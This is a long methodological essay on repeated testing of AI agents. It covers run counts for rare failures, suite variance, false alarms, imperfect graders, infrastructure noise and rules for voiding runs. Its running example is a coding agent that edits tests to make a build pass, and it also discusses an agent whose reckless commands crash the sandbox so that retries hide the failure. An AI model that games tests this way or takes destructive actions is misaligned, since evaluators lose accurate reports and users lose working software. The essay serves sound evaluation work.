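Requiring ten clean runs is the strictest rule in the table, but an agent that edits tests in one run out of ten still passes about a third of the time. None of the five rules is much use for checking that a behaviour occurs in less than 1% of runs.

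In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) describes a method in which one coding agent turns a written specification into tests and another rewrites a prompt until the tests pass. For ordinary test cases, Rehan suggests ten runs with a pass rate of at least 0.9, which is the last rule in the table. For high-risk cases, Rehan recommends 50 runs without a failure. Rehan did not apply these rules in the paper's experiments.

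Requiring 50 clean runs is a sensible guard against common failures, because an agent that fails 10% of the time has only a 0.5% chance of passing. But an agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 61% chance, so whether the rule suits a high-risk case depends on how often the agent will face that situation.

### Who sets the limit

The formulas convert a chosen limit into a number of runs, but often nobody has chosen a limit. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose main product helps to certify the security of medical devices. The product feeds a device many automatically generated inputs and watches for vulnerabilities. Böhme wanted to know how long it had to run without finding one before the company would certify a device.

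The certification scheme specified neither this nor how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. The individual security researcher decided both, mostly from experience. Böhme argues that the certification authority should set measurable limits and that researchers should give testers the statistical tools to check them.

The same division of work makes sense for a language model. A tester can calculate how many runs it takes to rule out p = 0.01, but has no special authority to decide that one edited test in a hundred is acceptable. The people who answer for the consequences should decide that, based on how many times customers will use the agent and how much damage each failure does.

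*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs, and doing more runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. The minimum should come first because a team that has just seen eight passes in ten can usually find reasons to accept 80%.

For grave harms, many people would, with good reason, choose the simplest limit and fail the agent if any run fails. If a single failure could delete a customer's database, the first one shows that the agent can do it, however many later runs pass.

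If a single failed run fails the test case, the verdict depends on the number of runs. An agent that fails each run with probability p = 0.01 has a 10% chance of a fail verdict in ten runs and a 95% chance in 300. A developer who tests more thoroughly is therefore more likely to have to report a failure, and one who wants a pass can do fewer runs. "No failures" means very little unless the report also gives the number of runs, and two companies that use this rule may be applying very different standards.

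ProbTest removes much of this freedom because the limit and the accepted chance of a miss determine the number of runs. But a long test that allows no failures will also reject agents that are well within the limit. With 299 runs, an agent with p = 0.001 gets a fail verdict 26% of the time, even though its failure rate is a tenth of the limit. If the team instead does 628 runs and allows up to two failures, it still has only a 5% chance of passing an agent with p = 0.01, and its chance of failing the agent with p = 0.001 drops to 2.6%.

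A single failure in a long test can count in a model's favour. In Kaur's comparison of failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a model with the higher rate should fail about five times in 520 runs, so a single failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1. If 0.5% is acceptable, a rule that fails the model for this result contradicts the team's own limit. If the team can't accept even one such failure, 0.5% was the wrong limit, since it allows one failure in every 200 uses.

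It therefore seems best to make two decisions separately. Somebody should read the transcript of every serious failure, however many runs it took to find, and may decide to stop the release because of what it contains. A verdict about the failure rate should use a limit and a number of runs that the team fixed in advance.

All these calculations also require independent runs. If a server problem affects ten runs at a time in the same way, 300 runs may carry little more information than 30.

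### Whether small samples underestimate failure

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compares small and large numbers of runs. It tests GPT-4o and three smaller models on prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of tests covering many kinds of risk. In the shallow test, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero. In the deep test, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Another language model graded the answers.

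Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples "systematically underestimates" the risk of failure. If "risk" means the average failure rate, this can't be right. Each run fails with probability p, so the expected share of failures is p whether there are three runs or 100. More runs only make the estimate more precise.

The chance of seeing at least one failure rises with the number of runs, n. For a prompt that fails with probability p = 0.05, that chance is 14% in three runs and 99.4% in 100. The share of prompts with no failures therefore falls as n grows, even if the model stays the same.

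A small sample usually makes a prompt that fails 5% of the time look safer than it is. In 86% of three-run tests, the observed failure rate will be zero. In the other 14%, it will be at least 33%, more than six times the true rate. The errors balance on average, but someone who looks at one prompt is far more likely to see an underestimate.

In the paper's shallow test, which ran each prompt three times on each model, 14.4% of all answers were failures. But 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures, so the remaining 18.3% must have failed in about 79% of their runs on average. Most of the failures thus came from prompts that failed nearly every time, which a single run would usually have caught. A shallow test usually misses prompts that fail only once in 20 or 50 runs.

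Broadwater (2026) gives a second account of the method, more careful in places, in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. Broadwater notes that average failure rates are already above zero with one sample per prompt, and infers from the calibration runs that shallow testing "may mischaracterize" the risk, but still concludes that it can substantially understate that risk. In the results for 90 prompts, the share of prompts without a failure was lower in the deep test for all four models, which follows arithmetically from running each prompt more times.

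The same paper compares two models that looked almost equally safe in the shallow test. Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. Over 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. According to Broadwater, shallow testing had hidden this difference.

The number of samples can't explain most of the gap between the shallow and deep scores. The scoring system gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a failure to refuse clearly, and 0 for a harmful or incoherent answer. By that system, the deep results score about 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, well below their shallow scores. With 270 shallow answers per model, chance is very unlikely to produce gaps this large. Something else probably differed between the two tests, such as how Broadwater graded the answers or combined the three grades for each prompt.

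Still, the deep test gives a usable failure rate for each prompt, which three runs can't. Broadwater finds that estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples and suggests stopping there. That may be enough for an average over 90 prompts. For a single prompt, though, five failures in 50 runs give a Wilson interval of 4% to 21%, so the true rate is still quite uncertain even if the estimate has mostly stopped changing.

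Broadwater estimates that testing a model on 225 prompts costs $0.06 with three samples per prompt and only $0.95 with 50. But Bhardwaj gives a cost of $5 to $15 per run for complex agents. At that price, 50 runs of one test case would cost $250 to $750, and the team would have to consider whether to spend the money on other test cases instead.

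## Many cases with few runs, or few cases with many

A team limited to 200 runs could run 200 test cases once each, 20 cases ten times each, or something in between. The right split depends on what the team wants to claim. Running many cases once each is usually the best way to estimate how often an agent edits tests on average. But the team needs far more than one run per case to claim that the agent behaves acceptably in every case.

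A suite's average can hold steady while the results of individual cases move a lot. For *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on authorization in business agents, researchers repeated 22 of the 100 tasks with five models, using three scored runs each time. Of the 110 combinations of task and model, 17 moved by at least 33 percentage points. No model's overall score moved by more than 1.33 points, partly because the other 78 tasks kept their old results. Over the 22 repeated tasks alone, that is still only about 6 points. (It was enough to swap the top two models.)

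### The variance of a suite's average

Suppose a suite has m cases with n runs each, and case i has its own failure rate pᵢ. Chance affects the average failure rate in two ways, through which cases the team happened to write and through how each run turned out. If the runs are independent and the cases are a random sample of the situations the team cares about,

variance of the average = B/m + W/(mn)

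B is the between-case variance, which measures how much the pᵢ differ from one another. W is the within-case variance, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

If the total number of runs, mn, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, but B/m shrinks as the number of cases grows. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends using every available case before repeating any.

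Suppose 90% of prompts never fail and 10% fail half the time. The average failure rate is 0.05, B is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225, and W is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The table compares four ways to divide 200 runs among prompts.

| Prompts × runs | Standard error | Prompts that can fail (expected) | Share of these that a team would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 0.015 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 × 2 | 0.019 | 10 | 25% |
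| 40 × 5 | 0.026 | 4 | 3% |
| 20 × 10 | 0.035 | 2 | 0.1% |

The team with 20 prompts also has a 12% chance of picking none that can fail, and would then report a perfect score.

Running each prompt once gives the best estimate of the average and finds the most problem prompts, about ten instead of two. But about 190 prompts pass, and about ten of those would fail half the time if run again. The results don't show which ten, so the team can't present the passing prompts as safe. With ten runs per prompt, the team could say something useful about every prompt it tested, but it could test only 20.

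A common mistake is to treat 20 prompts with ten runs each as 200 independent results, which gives a standard error of 0.015 instead of 0.035. One of Mustahsan and colleagues' own formulas does this, although the variance formula later in their paper is correct. The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. It is 0.47 in the example. The naive variance is too small by a factor of

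1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

or 5.3 here, so the standard error is too small by a factor of 2.3.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured this correlation by running agents 64 times on each question. It was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest GAIA questions, and 0.63 for GPT-5 with search. Wiedmann and colleagues use the same quantity to calculate how reliably an average of n runs separates different agent set-ups. For the prompts in the example, their formula gives a reliability of 0.47 for one run, 0.82 for five and 0.90 for ten, where 1 means all the observed differences between prompts are real.

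### When repeated runs are worth the money

The split between B and W entered the debate on model evaluations largely through *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen set. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

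Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In a true/false test with evenly spread pass rates, greedy decoding turns each rate into 0 or 1. W falls to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single sampled run, but more runs can no longer reduce it.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured B and W for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. About 80% of problems gave the same result in all five runs, so repetition had little variation to average out. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

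New problems cost money too. If writing a case costs as much as c runs, their formula for the best number of runs per case is

n = √(c × W/B)

On their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per problem are best when it costs as much as about 88 runs. In the example with the failing prompts, W/B is 1.1, so a case that costs as much as 25 runs should get about five runs. A realistic broken build can easily take a person hours to prepare, so some repetition may well be worthwhile for coding agents.

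*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes a stronger case for repeated runs because it compares pairs of models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so most of the effect of difficulty cancels out, leaving mostly variation between runs. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from sampling answers. Averaging 36 answers per question would let a researcher detect differences about a quarter as large as with one answer per question.

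These findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues mainly ask how well one model's score carries over to new problems, while Wang asks how well a test separates two models. Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, and on one coding benchmark Wang found that the choice of questions contributed more noise than sampling did at 0.2, but less at 0.8.

Regression testing resembles Wang's situation, since a team runs an old and a new version on the same cases. New cases would still be at least as good as repeated runs if they were free, but repeated runs come close. With 198 questions and Miller's assumptions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that a test detects 80% of the time from about 13 percentage points to about 7. (Miller's own figure for ten answers is 7.5, because the worked example understates how much pairing helps.)

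A team may also care only about the cases it has, such as a fixed list of prompts that a product must handle. The standard error then doesn't include B, because the cases aren't a sample, and in the example it is 0.011 for any split of 200 runs. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs as if they were independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems.

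### False alarms across many verdicts

If a suite gives a verdict on every case, each case is another chance of a false alarm. When m independent tests each fail at random with probability a, the chance that none fails is (1 − a)^m. To keep that chance at 90% or more, a can be at most

1 − 0.9^(1/m)

*Evals are not flaky tests* uses this reasoning to limit each test in a suite of 1,024 to one failure in 10,000 runs. For a suite of 16, the limit is about one in 150. The post estimates that confirming the stricter rate for a single test would take roughly 30,000 runs without a failure.

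Few teams can expect a sampling model to be that reliable on every case, so the verdict rule has to allow some failures. Suppose a team accepts a failure rate of 0.1, runs each of 100 cases 20 times, and raises an alert when a case fails at least six runs. If every case has a true failure rate of 0.1, each has a 1.1% chance of a false alarm, but the suite has a 68% chance of at least one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of verdicts. If the limit for the whole suite is 5%, the limit for each case is 0.05%, which raises the threshold from six failures to eight.

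| Alert threshold | Chance of any false alarm in 100 cases | Chance of catching a case with p = 0.3 | Chance of catching a case with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 68% | 58% | 98% |
| 8 of 20 | 4% | 23% | 87% |

So the correction more than halves the chance of noticing that a failure rate has tripled, though more data can make up for this. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a sample-size formula for comparing two models. By that formula, correcting for 40 comparisons takes about 2.1 times as much data per comparison as making no correction, at the same power. Correcting for 1,000 takes about three times as much, so the data needed per comparison grows slowly with the number of comparisons.

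Holm's method applies the full Bonferroni limit to the most extreme result and relaxes it step by step for the others. It never detects fewer true effects than Bonferroni, but the gain can be small. In one set of simulations with pass/fail scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), it raised the chance of finding a true effect from 12% to 13.4%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the fail verdicts, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it for exploratory work, noting that 60 tests at the usual 5% level produce about three false discoveries by chance.

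The choice should depend on what happens after a fail verdict. If the verdict only sends someone to read transcripts, a few false alarms do little harm, so the lenient procedure makes sense. If it blocks a release, the stricter correction is easier to justify, except for severe behaviour, where a team may prefer false alarms to missed failures.

Missed failures don't accumulate in the same way if every case has to pass. If an unacceptable case has a 5% chance of passing, the suite containing it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other cases there are.

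### Cases that fail together

The calculations so far assume that cases fail independently, but ordinary flaky tests often fail together. Parry, Hilton and colleagues ran each project's tests 10,000 times and clustered the tests by how much their lists of failed runs overlapped. Two login tests in the Apache Ambari project failed in exactly the same eight runs because they could not open a network connection. In the Alluxio project, 113 of the 116 flaky tests formed a single cluster. The researchers inspected all 45 clusters and attributed 25 at least partly to network problems and 14 to outside services or libraries.

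When test failures are correlated, fewer builds have random failures, but those that do have more of them. If 1,024 tests formed groups of 13.5 that always failed together, each group could fail once in 720 runs, instead of once in 10,000, and the suite would still have a 90% chance of no random failure. But each time a group failed, the developer would see 13 or 14 failures with one cause. The Bonferroni correction is still valid for correlated failures, though it is stricter than necessary.

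Test prompts for a language model can be correlated because they share wording. If a team writes 200 prompts from 20 templates, and failure rates within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 5.5 times what it would be for unrelated prompts. The average is then about as precise as one from 36 unrelated prompts.

Real benchmarks show effects of this size. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. For MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was nearly two. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten models on MMLU-Pro were too small for the benchmark to resolve. Allowing for correlation within the benchmark's 14 subjects raised the count to six.

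Wording that every case shares is harder to spot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes a separate variance term for prompt wording. If all 200 cases contain the sentence "make the build pass", adding more cases with that sentence won't average out its effect, so the team has to vary the wording too.

A shared server or tool causes a different problem, because it affects runs that happen at the same time. If the program that runs the project's tests breaks for an hour, the agent can't check its repairs in any of the cases it attempts then, and it may edit more tests. A team that runs the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon could mistake the extra edits for a regression. Alternating the two versions throughout the day makes that mistake much less likely.

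### What runs cost in 2026

A run can cost anywhere from a few cents to more than $10. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run, but paid $227 for the 7,605 runs in the AgentAssay experiments, or about 3 cents each. At June 2026 prices, one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935 with three leading models, or $1.40 to $1.90 per run (Shi, Sun and colleagues, *EarlyEval*, 2026). In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, a run cost about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5, $6 with GPT-6 Astra and under $2 with small models.

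The table applies four such prices to a suite of 200 cases. The last column assumes 29 runs per case, because a case must pass 29 times in a row to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 with a 5% chance of a miss.

| Price per run | 200 cases, one run each | 200 cases, 29 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | $6 | $174 |
| $1.50 | $300 | $8,700 |
| $6 | $1,200 | $34,800 |
| $14 | $2,800 | $81,200 |

Most teams will have to choose between an average and a verdict on each case when a run costs $14, but they have little reason to choose when it costs 3 cents.

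Shi and colleagues shorten runs by stopping them once a program can predict the result. On SWE-bench Verified, this ended about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the agents' steps, with 95% of the predictions correct. Early stopping is less suitable for behavioural tests. In their main example, the agent made the right repair at step 23 of 45, and an observer who knew the solution could have stopped the run there. If the agent had gone on to edit a test at step 40, stopping at step 23 would have missed it.

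### More runs where results are mixed

Another way to save money is to run every case a few times to estimate its pass rate p, then use those estimates to divide the remaining runs among the cases. For estimating the average pass rate, the best number of runs for a case is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), a rule called Neyman allocation. A case that always passes or always fails needs hardly any runs, and one that fails half the time needs the most.

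Nobody knows p in advance, so *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes estimating the variation from a first round of runs. The weakness is that a case with identical results in that round appears to have no variation and gets no further runs. With a first round of three runs, this happens to 73% of cases with p = 0.1.

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by combining each case's results with the pattern across the whole suite, so that three passes don't count as proof that p = 0. Every case also gets at least one run in the second round. The method was tested on 107 combinations of model and benchmark. Compared with giving every case the same number of runs, it reduced the variance of the average by 12.8% with a budget of eight runs per case and by 33.6% with 64. Perfect knowledge of every p would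 have reduced it by about 60%.

These savings apply only to W, because extra runs can't make up for a narrow choice of cases. They also apply only to the average. If a team wants to show that every case has a failure rate below 1%, a case that has already failed three of five runs needs no more runs. The cases that haven't failed yet do need more, but Neyman allocation gives them the fewest.

A second round can also bias the average. Suppose the team with 200 prompts runs each one once, then repeats only the failures nine more times each. The true average failure rate is 5%, and about ten prompts fail in the first round. If the team calculates a failure rate for each prompt and averages those rates, it gets about 2.75%, because the repeats correct for unlucky failures but not for lucky passes. If it divides all failures by all runs, it gets 19%, because the prompts that failed in the first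 round account for a third of the runs. If it counts a prompt as passed when any repeat passes, it will report almost no failures.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the average from the first round only and use the repeats to study individual prompts. Shen and colleagues keep both rounds. They calculate an average over all cases for each round and combine the two with a weight w that they fix before any runs:

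estimate = w × first-round average + (1 − w) × second-round average

This is unbiased because the second round covers every case with new runs and the first-round results can't affect w. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses fixed weights for the same reason when people grade the outputs in two rounds.

Some repeats are harmless because they don't depend on whether the model did well. *Async-RBench* (2026) repeated a run only if a documented infrastructure fault had made it impossible to score, never because the score was low. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) has a similar rule and keeps the records of both attempts, so outsiders can check that nobody replaced a valid failure with a later success.

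## When the grader or the harness is what varies

An infrastructure fault is a good reason to repeat a run, because the agent wasn't tested fairly. A grader can also fail an agent that did nothing wrong. In both cases the failure comes from the measuring apparatus, as most flaky failures in ordinary software do, so reruns and quarantine make much more sense here than for the agent's own behaviour. The hard part is establishing that the apparatus caused a particular failure.

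### What an imperfect grader reports

Suppose a grader misses a share m of the bad runs and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. If the agent's true failure rate is p, then on average

observed failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The table assumes m = 20% and f = 2%.

| True failure rate (p) | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 2.8% |
| 0.1 | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 41% |

The two errors cancel out only when p = f/(f + m), which is about 9% here. The grader makes the agent look worse than it is below that point and better above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect for accuracy scores. Behavioural tests mostly concern low failure rates, where false flags can outnumber real failures. At p = 0.01, 71% of the flagged runs are good.

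More runs don't remove this bias, because they bring the observed rate closer to the value in the table, not to p. Under a strict rule such as "fail if any run fails", more runs also make a good agent more likely to get a failing verdict. If the agent never fails and f = 2%, it gets a failing verdict 18% of the time with ten runs and 87% of the time with 100. With the 299 runs that a team needs to rule out p = 0.01, it would get one almost every time. To give a perfect agent a 95% chance of passing that 299-run test, the grader could wrongly flag no more than one good run in about 5,800.

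A simple program may be that accurate, such as the grader in the running example, which only compares the test file before and after the run. But a program can make the same mistake every time. If the harness reformats all files at the end of a run, the grader will flag every run. If the agent edits the test, gets the build to pass and then restores the original, the grader will miss the edit. Flawed test cases are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and rerunning a broken task doesn't fix it.

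### Graders that contradict themselves

A language model that grades answers for harmfulness can give different grades to the same text. In Larsen's study of refusals, the Claude grader labelled the two responses differently in 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

If a grader wrongly flags each good response with probability f, two gradings of the same response disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). Disagreement rates of 3.61% and 0.44% would then mean that f is about 1.8% and 0.2%, respectively. This conversion is rough because Larsen used three labels and the contradictions probably cluster on borderline responses. Still, it suggests that f = 2% is realistic.

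Graders contradict themselves more often when the choice is close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and randomized their order, so this is a demanding test. Graders also contradict themselves more at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

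Self-contradiction reveals only the random part of a grader's error, because a grader that always makes the same mistake is consistent. Larsen had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label 35,005 of the same responses. Llama labeled 5.6% of them as full compliance, while Claude labeled 8.3% that way. In 940 cases Claude labeled a response as full compliance and Llama labeled it as a refusal, and the reverse happened only six times. Random noise wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern, so the two graders were applying different standards to the same written criteria.

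Grading each run several times reduces the random part of the error. A majority vote is legitimate for combining gradings of the same run, because a finished run either contains an edited test or doesn't, but it is a poor rule for combining different runs. If f = 2% and the errors are independent, a majority of three gradings wrongly flags only 0.12% of good runs, and the chance that a perfect agent fails because of a false flag somewhere in 100 runs falls from 87% to 11%. Repeated grading doesn't remove the systematic part of the error. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and found that repeated grading made the scores more stable but no closer to human scores.

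A person can also read every flagged transcript, which is practical when there are few. This removes false flags but doesn't find failures the grader missed, so it can only lower the observed failure rate. A surprising flag isn't necessarily a mistake. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes 25 apparent false alarms by graders checking for factual errors. On inspection, 22 of the answers contained an error other than the expected one, and none of the 25 was a clear false alarm.

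A fairer check includes runs that the grader passed and hides its verdicts from the reviewer. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) did this for three graders, with ten runs each, including negative and borderline cases. The reviewer agreed with one grader on seven of its ten runs. The paper attributes the disagreement to the reviewer misreading the criteria, so human grades need checking too. Ten runs may reveal a badly miscalibrated grader, but they are too few to show that f is below 1%.

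### Correcting for a known error rate

If a team knows m and f, it can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed failure rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. It converts an observed rate of 2.8% back to the true 1%. To estimate m and f, people grade a sample of runs and compare their grades with the grader's. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test runs and this human-graded sample.

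The size of the human-graded sample limits how precise the corrected failure rate can be. If people have graded 100 good and 100 bad runs, and the estimates are again f = 2% and m = 20%, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points even with an unlimited number of test runs. That error is too large to tell whether p is 1%.

The people could instead grade the agent's own runs and skip the model grader. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad runs has to be right at least 85% of the time at p = 0.5, and just over 99% of the time at p = 0.01, before the correction beats human grading alone. None of the seven graders they tested on human votes between chatbots was good enough, although one model qualified on an easier benchmark.

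For a pass/fail verdict, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) moves the limit instead of correcting the result. With the same error rates, a limit of 1% becomes a limit of 2.8% on the observed rate. The method then subtracts a margin for uncertainty about the grader. With 100 good and 100 bad runs graded by people, 10,000 test runs and a 5% chance of a wrong pass, the limit on the observed rate falls to about 0.5%. Even a perfect agent would fail, because the grader flags about 2% of its runs. The method is more useful for looser limits, such as the 25% in the paper's main illustration.

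Sometimes the correction isn't possible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a transaction agent and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. The paper argues that such a result gives no information about the true rate without independent human data. That is correct if nobody has measured the grader's miss rate, m. If a team knows that m is 80% and that the misses are independent, 299 runs without a flag rule out failure rates above 5%, whereas with a perfect grader they would rule out rates above 1%. But a grader may miss the same kind of failure every time, and then no number of runs of that test case will reveal it.

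Human grading would be cheaper if a team could measure m and f once and reuse them for every new version of the agent. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the grader's error rates stay the same, even if the agent's failure rate changes. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader's error rates can differ between models. When the same grader was used to compare two models on biology questions, 1 − m − f was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models could even make the better one appear worse with high confidence.

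The same thing could happen in a regression test. Suppose the new version of an agent never misbehaves but writes longer explanations, which raise f from 2% to 5%. A team that still uses the old f will calculate a failure rate of 3.8% and report a regression.

A change in the grader can also look like a change in the agent. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer grading models, and the scores shifted in all five, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. A team can likewise regrade a fixed set of saved transcripts whenever it or its provider updates the grader.

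### Infrastructure noise

Runs also fail because a time limit expires, memory runs out, a tool breaks or a provider rejects requests that arrive too quickly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of one of these causes. The company was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of sandbox errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system killed a sandbox as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system let sandboxes exceed them briefly.

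Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

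Providing up to three times the recommended resources made the test more reliable without making it noticeably easier, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems in ways that a tighter limit had ruled out, such as installing large packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, but didn't measure this formally.

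These results show why a team can't just delete crashed runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of all runs and 5.8% crash. Leaving out the crashes raises its score to 53%, although most of those runs were on track to fail. It is better to repair the harness and rerun the affected cases.

Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which also gives every task eight hours, so leading models rarely run out of time. Users can now tell from the version number whether they need new runs, because the agent's environment changed, or can regrade saved results, because only the grader did. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the largest gains from an earlier update, which changed 28 tasks, came where outdated components, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications had caused failures. Quarantining such a task until somebody repairs it doesn't hide bad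 behaviour by the agent, as long as the team says which tasks it left out.

### When a run may be void

Rerunning, looking for the root cause and quarantining are all reasonable responses to a faulty harness, but they also make it easy to discard unwelcome results. The team should therefore void a run only for reasons that it set in advance and checks in every run, whatever the grade. It should also count and report the void runs.

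Checking passes as well as failures matters because it is easy to find an excuse to void a failed run. Suppose the coding agent edits the test with probability p = 0.1, and half of all logs contain a harmless warning about a slow network. If a team voids and repeats only the failed runs with this warning, it will measure a failure rate of 5.3%. If it voids and repeats every run with the warning, it will still measure 10% but need twice as many runs.

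Drug makers face the same temptation when a sample fails a laboratory test. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) says that a company shouldn't blame the laboratory for a failed result unless an investigation clearly establishes a cause there. The company has to document the investigation either way. According to PharmTech's *FDA's new guidance for industry*, the guidance also rejects averaging the original result with later retests, because that "hides variability". Graham, a British inspector of contract laboratories, writes in *Out of Specification Guidance* (2018) that the most common deficiency is voiding a failed result based on theories without real evidence.

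These investigations begin with a failed result, so they don't treat passes and failures alike. Another part of the guidance does, for laboratories that measure a reference solution at intervals. If the solution gives the wrong reading, the laboratory should discard all the data from the suspect period. Similarly, a team testing agents could run a short script with a known result between the real runs. If the script fails, the team would discard every run since the script last succeeded, including the passes.

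Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), separates some of these cases. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a model's answer in the wrong format counts as incorrect, because the model produced it. If the grader's output is unreadable, the run gets no score and is left out of the average. Inspect records both outcomes. By contrast, a guide from LangChain, which makes tools for building and testing AI applications, describes an option that leaves failed runs out of the log so that the team can repeat them. A team that uses this option should keep its own count of failed runs.

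Readers can use the count to work out how much the missing runs could change the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. A team can also set a maximum error rate in advance. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits* gives the example of an evaluation that fails as a whole if more than 10% of its samples have errors.

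### When the agent crashes the sandbox

Suppose the coding agent crashes the sandbox by starting hundreds of test processes at once and using up its memory. UK AISI lists "a container that died" among temporary faults that a retry may fix. A team could adopt that as a reason to void a run beforehand, apply it to every run and report the number of void runs. The team would meet the condition but still discard a failure that the agent caused.

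Retrying crashed runs is most misleading when the test case checks for reckless commands. If the agent issues such a command in 10% of runs, and each one destroys the sandbox before the grader can act, the harness will retry those runs and record no failures.

The condition must therefore also require that the reason be a cause outside the agent. "Another job used up the host's memory" is such a cause, and the host's records can confirm it, whereas "the sandbox died" is only a symptom. The team can also replay the agent's recorded commands in a fresh sandbox, without the model. If the sandbox dies again, the commands probably caused it. The FDA similarly suggests putting the same solution through an instrument again when a temporary malfunction is suspected. Running the agent again would be a different test, because it might choose other commands.

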